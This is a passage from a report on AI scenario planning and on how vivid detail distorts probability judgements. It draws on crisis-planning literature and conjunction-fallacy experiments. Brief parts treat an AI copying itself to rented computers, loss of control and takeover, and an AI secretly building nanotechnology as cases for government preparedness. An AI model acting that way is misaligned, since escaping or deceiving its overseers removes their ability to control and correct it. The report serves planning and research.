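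None of the nine questions is about whether superintelligence arrives. The closest is whether AI can make AI research three times as fast. That could be true for years before superintelligence arrives, or even if it never does. Even if everyone knew superintelligence would arrive, they would still disagree about whether it could build self-copying machines.

Leaving inventions out also limits the number of combinations, which doubles with every extra yes-or-no question. Adding the five candidates from the start of this report would raise the number from 512 to 16,384, and the team wanted about ten stories at most.

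The omission is easy to defend in The Plateau, where AI agents lose track of long tasks and specialised biological models still can't simulate particular viral mutations accurately. AI of that kind would do little to bring nanotechnology closer. In Big AI, agents transform drug discovery, but people still set their goals and check their work. Take-off is a much harder case, because its author has to decide what a superintelligence invents. The nine answers don't help with that, and neither do the numbers that accompany the scenarios, which cover only the size of training runs and the automation of AI research.

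One of the team's drafting rules required any scenario without powerful downloadable models to explain why it had none. An author could usefully do the same for nanotechnology by explaining in a sentence why the superintelligence hasn't built it.

### Choosing for variety

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues against starting with the most likely scenarios, because even the most likely one probably won't happen as written, and experts disagree too much about AI for a ranking by likelihood to mean much. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. This was roughly the right kind of disaster, but the country hadn't prepared for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

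Ranking by likelihood also removes most speculative technologies before anyone examines them. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below once in 100,000 years. Under the two-year limit, a government would probably never write a scenario about nanotechnology.

Mengesha and colleagues collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The scenarios cover four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type, they choose three yes-or-no distinctions, which give eight combinations, and look for a published scenario to fit each combination. The three for loss of control are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether the AI has been improving itself. The collection has 28 scenarios, seven of which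 threaten human existence.

The next step is to ask what a government would have to be able to do in each scenario. If an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the company renting out the computers shut the model down. A government can prepare for this without knowing how likely it is.

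Their warning about badly chosen sets draws on US emergency planning. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the federal government used, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities officials thought they needed. If every scenario counts equally, an ability that helps only against terrorism is useful in 80% of them, while one that helps only in the other three is useful in 20%. The set therefore gave terrorism four times as much weight as everything else combined, though the planners may not have intended this.

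The same thing could happen with takeover scenarios. If 12 out of 15 used hacking and manipulation, stronger computer security would look useful in most of them, but it would look nearly useless if 12 used nanotechnology instead. RAND's study of extinction risk, which considered only nuclear war, disease and climate change, shows how much the choice of threats can matter.

How varied a scenario set is depends on which differences its planners count. Mengesha and colleagues use six distinctions across their four types of crisis, and none concerns the tools an AI uses. A takeover with existing drones and one with self-copying machines could therefore fill the same place in the set. When several scenarios fit, the researchers prefer the more severe one, which might favour self-copying machines, but only if somebody has already published a suitable scenario. Planners interested in speculative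 technology could add a distinction between existing tools and new inventions, and the set would then have to include both.

They acknowledge this limit and write that "a different team would draw a different space". Their results are also preliminary, because they rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, with at most two raters for each. In this trial, coordination within and between governments was useful under most of the priorities a government might have. The ability to contain an AI stood out when they looked for abilities that only the worst scenarios required.

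This suggests a practical test for adding a technology to a planning set. If a nanotechnology scenario requires the same detection, coordination and shutdown powers as the existing scenarios, planners gain little from including it. If it requires something new, such as a way to detect tiny machines in the air, it may be worth including even if it is unlikely.

### Technologies that fit into an experiment

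*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes psychology experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. Participants read about a future product, try a mock-up or enter a virtual-reality simulation, and researchers measure what they do. In their own work on driverless cars, Rahwan and his colleagues collected over 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Earlier surveys had found that people wanted driverless cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers.

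An experiment like this is useful only if the imagined technology resembles the one that eventually arrives. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of researchers who, about 20 years ago, surveyed people on whether they would be comfortable using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities. Nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction, so the answers did little to predict how people would react to the real products.

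They therefore recommend choosing technologies by three rough criteria:

- **Readiness:** There should be at least a small-scale prototype, which is level 4 on a nine-level scale that NASA developed.
- **Speed of effects:** The effects should appear quickly enough to measure. Researchers can ask whether people would accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but not easily how the stigma attached to the rejected traits would change over decades.
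- **Size of effects:** The technology should change some things and leave most of life familiar.

Rahwan and colleagues measure impact with a scale by the researcher Mario Coccia, which sorts past technologies into low, medium and high impact. The high group includes the internet ("very strong"), and steam power and electricity ("revolutionary"). Rahwan and colleagues prefer the low and medium groups, where they put text messages, credit cards and in-vitro fertilisation. They admit that nobody has a comparable scale for future technologies, so a researcher has to guess the impact before applying the rule.

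They avoid the largest changes for a practical reason. A participant can imagine sitting in a driverless car because the road, the passengers and the law are mostly the same as today. If a treatment let people live for centuries, the participant would also have to imagine new kinds of career, marriage and inheritance, and answers would depend more on these guesses than on the treatment. For AI, they recommend studying narrower uses, such as self-driving or deciding which patients to treat first, and they consider civilisation-changing scenarios hard to test.

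These criteria would be a bad way to choose technologies for a scenario of transformative AI. Such AI is by definition in the same high-impact group as steam power, so a scenario limited to low and medium impacts would have to leave it out. Nanotechnology and human brain emulation would also fail on readiness, although a superintelligence might change how soon they are ready.

The method is more useful for testing parts of a scenario. AI 2040, for instance, relies on lie detectors to make international agreements more stable. Rahwan and colleagues suggest experiments on whether automated lie detection would make people quicker to accuse each other. Researchers could also test whether negotiators trust a detector's result. Laboratory experiments couldn't show that two governments would keep a treaty for ten years, but they might reveal a reason the detectors would do more harm than the scenario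 assumes.

### What forecasting methods lack

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues finds that forecasting of advanced AI has few of the checks that more established fields rely on. Nobody can score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because it hasn't happened yet. Small teams build the influential models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them or test their assumptions. The review recommends forecasting tournaments on questions that will have answers within 6 to 24 months, and separate teams to find faults in leading forecasts.

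It also finds no tested model of how a new AI ability changes society. Even the effect on one profession can be surprising. In a METR trial of early-2025 coding tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Later tools may well have changed the result. Still, if programmers misjudge the effect of a tool they have just used, a panel will find it much harder to estimate how AI would affect laboratory chemistry.

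Sarma and colleagues discuss brain emulation as an alternative route to human-level AI, but they don't offer a procedure for deciding which other inventions a scenario should contain. Their recommendation that forecasters ask conditional questions points towards one. They recommend such questions because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a given policy would change that chance. Their examples are about investment and diplomacy, but forecasters can ask the same kind of question about inventions.

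### How one development changes the odds of another

In cross-impact analysis, forecasters list several possible developments, estimate how likely each one is, and estimate how much each would raise or lower the chances of the others. The Centre for Future Generations used a simple version when it removed pairs of answers that didn't fit together, treating each pair as either allowed or forbidden. The full method also covers pairs that are possible but unlikely.

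Take superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving within the period of a scenario. Nanotechnology has a 50% chance of arriving in that period if superintelligence does, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. There are four possible worlds:

| World | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 0.30 × 0.50 | 15.0% |
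| Only superintelligence arrives | 0.30 × 0.50 | 15.0% |
| Only nanotechnology arrives | 0.70 × 0.02 | 1.4% |
| Neither arrives | 0.70 × 0.98 | 68.6% |

The overall chance of nanotechnology is the sum of the two worlds that contain it:

0.150 + 0.014 = 0.164, or 16.4%.

If the author makes no assumption about AI, nanotechnology is unlikely and a forecast can reasonably leave it out. But an author writing about superintelligence has already ruled out the two worlds without it. In the remaining two, nanotechnology is as likely to arrive as not, so leaving it out needs as much justification as including it. The 16.4% figure is wrong for that author because it also averages over the worlds without superintelligence, which have 70% of the probability and almost never contain nanotechnology.

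The order in which an institution makes its decisions therefore affects which technologies its scenarios include. If it starts by listing technologies and dropping any with less than a 20% chance, it drops nanotechnology before considering the superintelligence scenario, where nanotechnology has a 50% chance. The institution should choose each scenario's main assumptions first and then ask which inventions are likely under them.

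Conditional probabilities also separate two disputes that people often confuse: how likely superintelligence is, and whether nanotechnology belongs in a scenario that includes it. Suppose two forecasters both give nanotechnology a 50% chance with superintelligence and a 2% chance without it. If one gives superintelligence a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%, their overall figures for nanotechnology are 6.8% and 30.8%, even though they agree about its chances in a scenario with superintelligence. Scepticism about AI timelines is therefore not in itself a reason to leave nanotechnology out of a scenario that assumes superintelligence.

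The method can also expose contradictions. A panel might give superintelligence a 30% chance, nanotechnology a 50% chance if superintelligence arrives, and nanotechnology only a 5% chance overall. These answers can't all be right, because the first two imply a 15% chance that both arrive, and nanotechnology can't be less likely overall than that. The panel has to change at least one answer, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

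A forecaster has to state the conditions carefully. A 50% estimate might be an average of an 80% chance if robots can run most laboratory work and a 20% chance if they can't, with both cases equally likely. A scenario in which robots do run most laboratory work should then use 80%. The date matters too, because a superintelligence that arrives a month before the scenario ends has little time to build anything.

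These refinements quickly become a lot of work. Six developments require 30 estimates of how each one affects each of the others, and these still miss effects that two developments have only in combination. Hanson's rule of one main technology at a time avoids nearly all of this work, but it can't show how inventions affect each other.

### Who supplies the odds

Cross-impact analysis is a way to work out what a panel's estimates imply, but it doesn't supply the estimates. One of titotal's critics guessed a 50% chance for powerful nanofactories in general, which happens to be the figure in the example, but only about 5% for diamond-like ones. So even a single forecaster could include "nanotechnology" or leave it out, depending on the definition used in the question.

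The choice of experts matters just as much. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people who worked directly for industry and looked for knowledge of AI forecasting, Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological risks, among other subjects. It doesn't mention molecular manufacturing or neuroscience. A panel chosen this way is better able to judge an arms race than whether a superintelligence could assemble diamond.

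The list of experts also includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of robot factories. They are obvious people to ask, but including them means the formal set isn't fully independent of the scenarios that individual authors wrote. If they share a mistaken view about how fast robots can multiply, agreement between their scenarios and the Centre's isn't much evidence for it.

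Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers may not be good at forecasting, and skilled forecasters often don't know the technology. Nobody has the evidence to say how much weight to give each group. The review recommends bringing in historians of technology and other outsiders. A panel on nanotechnology would also need chemists and people who have tried to automate laboratories.

To make the judgements easier to inspect, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that raters write down their reasons before giving scores, and that several raters score some of the same cases. If two raters disagree, others can then see whether they disagree about the facts or only use the scale differently. In Mengesha and colleagues' own trial, however, the research team did the rating itself.

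Averaging a panel's answers can hide disagreement. If half the panel gives nanotechnology a 90% chance after superintelligence and the other half gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes. The Centre for Future Generations handled a similar disagreement better in Arms Race. The team had assumed that the race would lead to open conflict, some of the feedback suggested a long standoff, and the published scenario has an ending for each. An institution could likewise write one ending in which superintelligence soon builds self-copying machines and another in which this still requires years of laboratory work.

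## Whether fiction-like detail misleads

An institution that includes nanotechnology in a scenario must also decide how much detail to give. "The superintelligence invents a decisive technology" is more likely to come true than a page describing a machine, its fuel and the year it appears, because each added claim could be wrong. Readers may find the detailed version more believable, though. Amodei worried that a science-fiction tone makes people take claims less seriously, but psychologists have mostly studied the opposite problem, in which detail makes a story more convincing than it should be.

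### Forecasters and an invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations that year.

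The forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.) By the conjunction rule, the second figure can't be higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. An estimate of 0.14% for both events would be consistent with the first figure only if relations never broke down without an invasion. If half of all breaks came with an invasion, the estimate for both would have to be 0.07%, about a seventh of what the forecasters gave.

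Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other events, including a flood that 245 students judged:

| Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations | Soviet invasion of Poland, and the break | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California that causes such a flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |
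| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and the fall | 0.22% | 0.36% |

In each case the extra detail gives a reason for the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an invasion is to cause a break in diplomatic relations than to judge how likely both are to happen. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second.

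The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. The second group may have judged the story too likely. Or the first group may have judged the break too unlikely because nobody reminded them of Poland, in which case the detail was useful. Similarly, people who hear only that AI might take over may give this too low a probability because they can't think of how it would happen. A story would then correct their estimate as well as distort it. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

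### Which details make a story more convincing

The best-known problem in the paper describes Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, but 85% chose it. When other participants were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all got the comparison right. The feminist detail misled people because it fitted the description.

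Expertise in the subject gave little protection. Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, including an unlikely symptom and the same symptom together with a typical one. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the pair above the unlikely symptom alone.

A detail can also make an event seem more likely by explaining it. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he is a drug addict". In another group, the first finding included a motive, that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from problems like this that a motive or cause has this effect if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to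 the reader at once.

Not every technology meets these conditions. A reader of AI 2027 may not have thought of converting car factories to make robots, but the idea explains where the robots come from, and governments did something similar in the Second World War. It meets all three conditions, so it could make the rest of the story seem more likely than it is. Molecular nanotechnology fails the second condition for a reader who thinks it is impossible, and it may even make the story less believable. Tversky and Kahneman found that when two details clashed, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby, people correctly judged the combination less likely than either part.

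The psychologist Katya Tentori describes a later test in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* Participants learned that someone had a degree in violin performance, then chose the most probable of three descriptions: an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Most participants thought owning an umbrella was more likely than giving music lessons. But 83% of those who wrongly chose one of the longer descriptions picked the one with music lessons. So people were drawn to the detail that the violin degree supported, although they considered the other detail more probable.

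Scenario writers are most tempted by details that the premise suggests. A story about superintelligence makes new weapons and self-copying machines seem fitting, but not the far more likely detail that most people in 2035 still live in buildings put up before 2025. A reader could therefore overestimate how likely the inventions in a story are, even if its author chose them carefully.

### Imagining, explaining and adding up

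Other experiments suggest that merely picturing an event can change how likely people think it is. In a study published in 1978 by the psychologist John Carroll, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election gave him a better chance than did people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Explaining an event had a similar effect in a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues. Participants read a patient's case history and explained how it could have led to a later event, such as suicide. They then thought the event more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

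Imagining an event can raise or lower people's estimates of how likely it is. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Students who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to picture strange ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A robot in a car factory is easy to picture and a machine that builds things atom by atom is hard to picture, so asking readers to imagine them could raise their estimates for the robot and lower them for the machine, whatever the real chances are.

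For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked experts to judge how likely different futures were for a country, such as Canada, and to work through more specific versions of each one. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea.

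Suppose an expert gives a country a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of staying together. The expert then reads about three different ways it could break up, finds each fairly convincing, and gives each a 20% chance. These add up to a 60% chance of a break-up, but the expert still gives the country a 70% chance of staying together, so the probabilities total 130%.

A reader who judges each ending in a set of AI scenarios separately could give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so the reader should check the total. This check works only for futures that exclude each other. A reader who gives nanotechnology, brain emulation and human intelligence enhancement a 50% chance each hasn't made a mistake, because all three could arrive.

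### How much depends on the wording

Critics have argued that participants in these experiments understood the questions differently from the experimenters. Tentori reviews the main objections and the attempts to test them:

- **What is left out:** Given a choice between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", people may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When researchers offered that as a separate answer, fewer people made the mistake, but most still did.
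- **The word "probable":** People may take it to mean believable or easy to imagine. Asking them to bet real money avoids the word, and again the error became less common without disappearing.
- **The word "and":** It can suggest a cause, as in "Sara will go to the party, and Mike will be extremely happy". One team reminded participants that both events had to happen for them to win their bet, and the error remained common.

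Tentori concludes that the wording of the original problems inflated the error rates, but that people can still err in more than half of all judgments when the wording is careful and the scenario is suitable.

The first objection doesn't apply to the forecasters in Istanbul, because each of them saw only one version and had no reason to read "a break in relations" as "a break without an invasion". The third objection might apply, because some forecasters may have estimated the chance of a break if the Soviet Union invaded, which would naturally be higher. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this confusion with a different problem, which asked what percentage of men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Participants who made the error gave an average answer of 45%. Another group estimated the percentage who had had a heart attack among men over 55, and their average was 59%. The first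 group had not simply answered the second question by mistake, though confusion between the two may still have raised their answers.

Small changes to the heart-attack problem helped a great deal:

| How the question was asked | Share of participants who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages of men with heart attacks, and of men over 55 with heart attacks | 65% |
| The same, but first estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
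| Numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, and first estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

Forecasters can use the same method. A panel could imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which superintelligence arrives, instead of asking how likely it is to arrive and build self-copying machines. The panel could then count how many of those futures also have the machines, a number that can't be larger than the first.

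Tversky and Kahneman also point out that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often people make this mistake in ordinary life. Their participants also had some excuse for preferring detail. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but more useful. A planner may reasonably prefer a detailed scenario for the same reason, as long as nobody treats its usefulness as evidence that it will happen.

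### Yudkowsky on details and on fiction

In 2007, fifteen years before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote two essays about how stories distort thinking about the future. One of them, *Burdensome Details*, uses the Istanbul experiment to argue that people should feel every added detail as a burden. Each forecaster in the experiment saw only one of the two versions, so they couldn't correct themselves by comparing them. Yudkowsky thinks they should still have noticed the word "and", and lowered their estimate by a factor of at least four.

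Yudkowsky suggests counting a claim's absurdity in bits, where each bit halves its probability. In a 1981 experiment he uses as an example, 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. If the aid cut has one bit of absurdity (a probability of 1 in 2) and the support for unwed mothers has four (1 in 16), the two together have five (1 in 32). Yudkowsky thinks people average the bits instead of adding them, so the believable claim makes the absurd one seem less absurd.

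Adding the bits works only if the claims are independent. Averaging also can't fully explain the error. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a student who runs the mile, 48% of participants ranked a combination of two results above both of its parts, whereas an average would fall between them. Yudkowsky's advice applies whatever the explanation is. He tells readers to take a story apart and ask of each detail, "How do we know this detail?" In his example, someone describes how China's rejection of an arms-control agreement leads to nanotechnological war, and he asks how the storyteller knows that it will be China.

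The same test applies to his own story in AGI Ruin. If a reader asks how he knows that the AI would use nanotechnology, he replies that it might use something else and that he is only giving a lower bound. That is a good answer as long as he doesn't claim that the particular story is likely. But the Linda problem suggests that readers may confuse the story with the general claim, however clearly he distinguishes them.

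The second essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, is about people who respond to any mention of advanced AI by citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat these films more like history than prophecy, as if the events had happened on another planet much like Earth. Yudkowsky admits to doing this himself. In a discussion about brain-computer interfaces, someone suggested that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect them to increase intelligence much, because an enhanced character in one of his books wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character.

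He argues that the structure of stories makes them poor evidence. A forecaster can give a 30% chance that the hero's weapon is a sword and a 20% chance that it is a crowbar, but a novelist has to pick one. Novelists also choose events that people will enjoy. He quotes Bostrom's remark that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, although this may be more likely than a heroic victory over invaders.

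A film can also influence which possibilities people discuss. Yudkowsky compares a specific prediction, such as AI keeping people in capsules, to a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence. Its probability before any evidence would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. About 98 bits would raise that to roughly one in five, enough to make the claim worth discussing, and only a few more would make it nearly certain. So someone who starts by asking whether the film is right has skipped almost all of the evidence needed to single out its claim.

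The two essays describe separate errors. The first is giving AI 2027 too high a probability because its events fit together so well. The second is treating its plot as evidence, as when a reader who thinks the scenario is very unlikely still argues that a robot economy can double in a year "because it did in AI 2027". Breaking the story into its parts corrects only the first error. To correct the second, the reader needs to find out what evidence the author based the claim on, which for the robot economy was a calculation from a car factory's output.

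The details an author includes may still be evidence of the author's beliefs. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says Vinge's portrayal of his character might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast. That evidence is weak in AI 2027, because Larsen wanted much more nanotechnology in the ending and lost the argument.

### When "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes a related complaint about ethics in *If and Then* (2007), arguing that discussions of future technology often begin with something that might be possible and end by treating it as on its way. One example is the argument that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise the economy. This uses a mere possibility to justify acting now.

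His clearest example is ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a form of murder. Some advocates turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Trends can also hide the assumption a forecast depends on. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. That forecast depends on what "a similar rate" means. Forty bits is about five letters, while a person speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 750 letters in that minute. Patients would reach that speed by about 2013 if their rate kept growing twentyfold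 every four years, but they would send only about 22 letters a minute in 2020 if it rose by the same number of bits each year.

Nordmann objects that this kind of reasoning is credulous and that it wastes people's limited ethical concern on incredible futures while real technologies need attention. He also thinks many of the resulting questions make no sense, because people today have no standpoint from which to judge beings with entirely different lives. He prefers to ask why we should now accept a particular promise about the future. His model is the response to climate change, in which people first checked whether the warming trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

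The first objection is a useful warning for scenario writers. In the earlier example, nanotechnology had a 50% chance of arriving if superintelligence did, but a 16.4% chance overall, so a reader who forgets the condition roughly triples the estimate. Nordmann also distinguishes between what the laws of physics allow and what people can build, which mattered in the dispute over Drexler's designs.

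But Nordmann's standard for what counts as incredible would have excluded AI too. He criticises Bostrom for arguing that human-level AI might exist by 2050 and that the possibility was therefore important to consider. He thought this treated the lack of a disproof as a reason for concern. Bostrom's advice looks much better now that governments write AI scenarios as part of ordinary planning. Someone who had followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have avoided some wasted debate about nanotechnology, but would also have started thinking about AI later.

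The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of criticism in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008). She argues that keeping ethical debate away from scenarios that seem too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of our most important ethical projects. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to stop speculating altogether, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that people forget a scenario is hypothetical. An ethicist can discuss a distant technology and still say clearly that it may never arrive.

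The argument continued for years. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, quotes a 2009 article in which Nordmann and Arie Rip complained that most ethics of nanotechnology was about things like mind-reading devices rather than gradual developments that mattered more. A later defence of speculation, *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and let people ask questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

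Nordmann's point about scarce attention depends on what the attention could achieve. A government might assign one official for a year to a technology with a 5% chance of arriving if early work would make a large difference, but ignore one with a 50% chance if nothing useful could be done yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly took nanotechnology seriously but saw limited value in preparing for it now.

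### One working path is enough

The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics of new technologies are often misled in the other direction, because they pick one way of building something, find a step that probably won't work, and conclude that nobody will ever build it. But engineers can replace the step, work around it or choose a different design, so a technology fails only if every path to it fails.

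People have flown with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets. A critic of the Wright brothers could have correctly said that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but this had no bearing on whether people could fly. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon programme pursued several uncertain methods at once because they needed only one to succeed.

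Gwern's example of a bad argument is about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. A critic lists four steps, such as dying in a hospital and the storage company staying in business, gives each a 10% chance, and multiplies them to get an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. Gwern replies that none of the steps is strictly necessary, because people who die outside a hospital can still be frozen, and bodies can stay frozen even if the company storing them goes bankrupt.

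This is a fair objection, but having alternatives doesn't always make a technology likely. If each of the four steps had three independent ways to succeed, each with a 10% chance, the overall probability would rise about fiftyfold, but only to about 0.5%. Gwern's historical examples are also all successes, and two had enormous budgets.

Gwern accepts that pointing to a single weak step is sometimes a valid argument against a technology, such as when a law of physics rules out every design, or when every design needs a step that nobody knows how to avoid. Repeated embryo selection, which came up in the dispute over AI 2040, has the second problem. It requires scientists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective way to do it. Writing a whole human genome from scratch has many possible methods, so Gwern would bet on it arriving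 first, even though embryo selection has a considerable head start.

Yudkowsky's warning about details is compatible with Gwern's point about paths, because Yudkowsky is discussing how likely a particular method is and Gwern is discussing how likely it is that at least one method works. So a forecaster could write that scientists learn to raise children's intelligence, describe genome synthesis as an example, and give a probability for each.

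Breaking a question into parts can therefore make an estimate too high or too low. Tetlock's experts considered several ways something could happen and gave it too much probability in total, while Gwern's critics consider several steps in one way of doing something and give it too little. A panel estimating the chance of self-copying machines could try both approaches. If listing the routes gives 60% and multiplying the steps gives 2%, the panel's estimate depends mostly on which method it uses.

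### Detail as a test of a plan

Detail can also show that a proposal doesn't work. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written while the group was preparing AI 2040, recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what would happen next, and whether people, companies and governments are acting in their own interests.

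Many proposals run into trouble at this point. Someone who wants to retrain workers replaced by AI has to say which jobs they would move to and how long before AI can do those too. Someone who wants America to win the AI race has to say what it would do after winning. A law that makes AI companies liable for damage has little effect on the main decision in AI 2027, where OpenBrain must either keep using a system it doesn't trust or let a Chinese rival overtake it.

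The method changed the group's own plan. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. When it wrote this down, it realised that each side would need ways to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

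A speculative technology can also enter a scenario this way, because the author's plan fails without it. Including it is legitimate in a recommendation, since a government can pay for the research, but it tempts the author to write in whatever the plan needs. After adding the crash programme, the author should ask what happens if it takes five years longer than expected.

Readers can use the method too. Buterin did something like this when he noticed that AI 2027's charts included cures for ageing while the people in the scenario had hardly any defence against a disease. He could make the objection only because the charts listed particular technologies. If they had listed only "dramatic progress in medicine", the problem would have been much harder to see.

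AI Futures Project admits that the method has drawbacks. An author can't easily write in a story that the government nationalises the AI companies "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which parts the author is sure of. Writing in detail can also make authors more confident while they remain confused about what they skipped. In a footnote, the group adds that authors may overrate a scenario because they have pictured it so thoroughly, like the people who imagined an election result. It considers fixation on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk and wants to write several. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) likewise warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to get stuck on their first estimate of a risk.

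Being able to write a coherent scenario for a policy also proves little about whether the policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a builder who can't produce a blueprint, but a blueprint alone isn't a good enough reason to hire someone. Likewise, if an author can't tell a coherent story in which an AI secretly builds nanotechnology, that is a reason to doubt that an AI could do it, but a coherent story shows only that the author has found no contradiction.

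### Readers of AI scenarios

The experiments on detail were about subjects other than AI. Tversky and Kahneman's participants judged personalities, illnesses, crimes, sports results and world events, usually from a sentence or a short paragraph. Tetlock's experts worked with longer scenarios, but these were about politics. Nordmann, Roache and Gwern make arguments and don't measure how readers respond.

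The conjunction rule also applies to AI, and the Istanbul result is a good reason to expect that professional forecasters would overrate a well-explained AI scenario too. The size of the effect is less clear. AI 2027 is far longer than a sentence about Poland, so it has many more chances to persuade, but its footnotes also mark where its authors are unsure. The effect of the strangest technologies is the hardest to predict, because a detail that seems impossible could lower a reader's estimate.

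The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, presents five scenarios for AI up to 2030 and the results of a public engagement exercise on how people perceived them. This comes closer to showing whether detail misleads, but measuring that requires comparing people who read different versions of a scenario.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly give readers one of three short scenarios that end with people losing control of AI by 2040. One would give no explanation, one would have the AI use robots from converted car factories, and one would have it use molecular nanotechnology. All readers would estimate the chance of people losing control by 2040 in any way. If the robot version produced higher estimates than the version without an explanation, the added detail would have changed how likely readers thought the outcome was, but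 researchers would still have to work out whether it had misled them or reminded them of something they had overlooked. Researchers could partly settle this by also asking how likely the full story was. If the robot group rated a robot takeover as more likely than the first group rated any takeover, it would be repeating the mistake made in Istanbul.

The nanotechnology version would test the fear that exotic inventions drive readers away. Researchers would need to ask beforehand whether each reader thought nanotechnology was possible, because opposite reactions from believers and sceptics could cancel out in an average. A month later, they could ask the same people when they expected nanotechnology to arrive. If those who had read about it gave earlier dates than the others, they would have treated an invented story as evidence.

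## How well past forecasters picked technologies

An author who includes nanotechnology in a scenario, or leaves it out, makes a claim about which inventions will arrive. People have made such claims for more than a century, and enough of their deadlines have passed that we can check how often they were right.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

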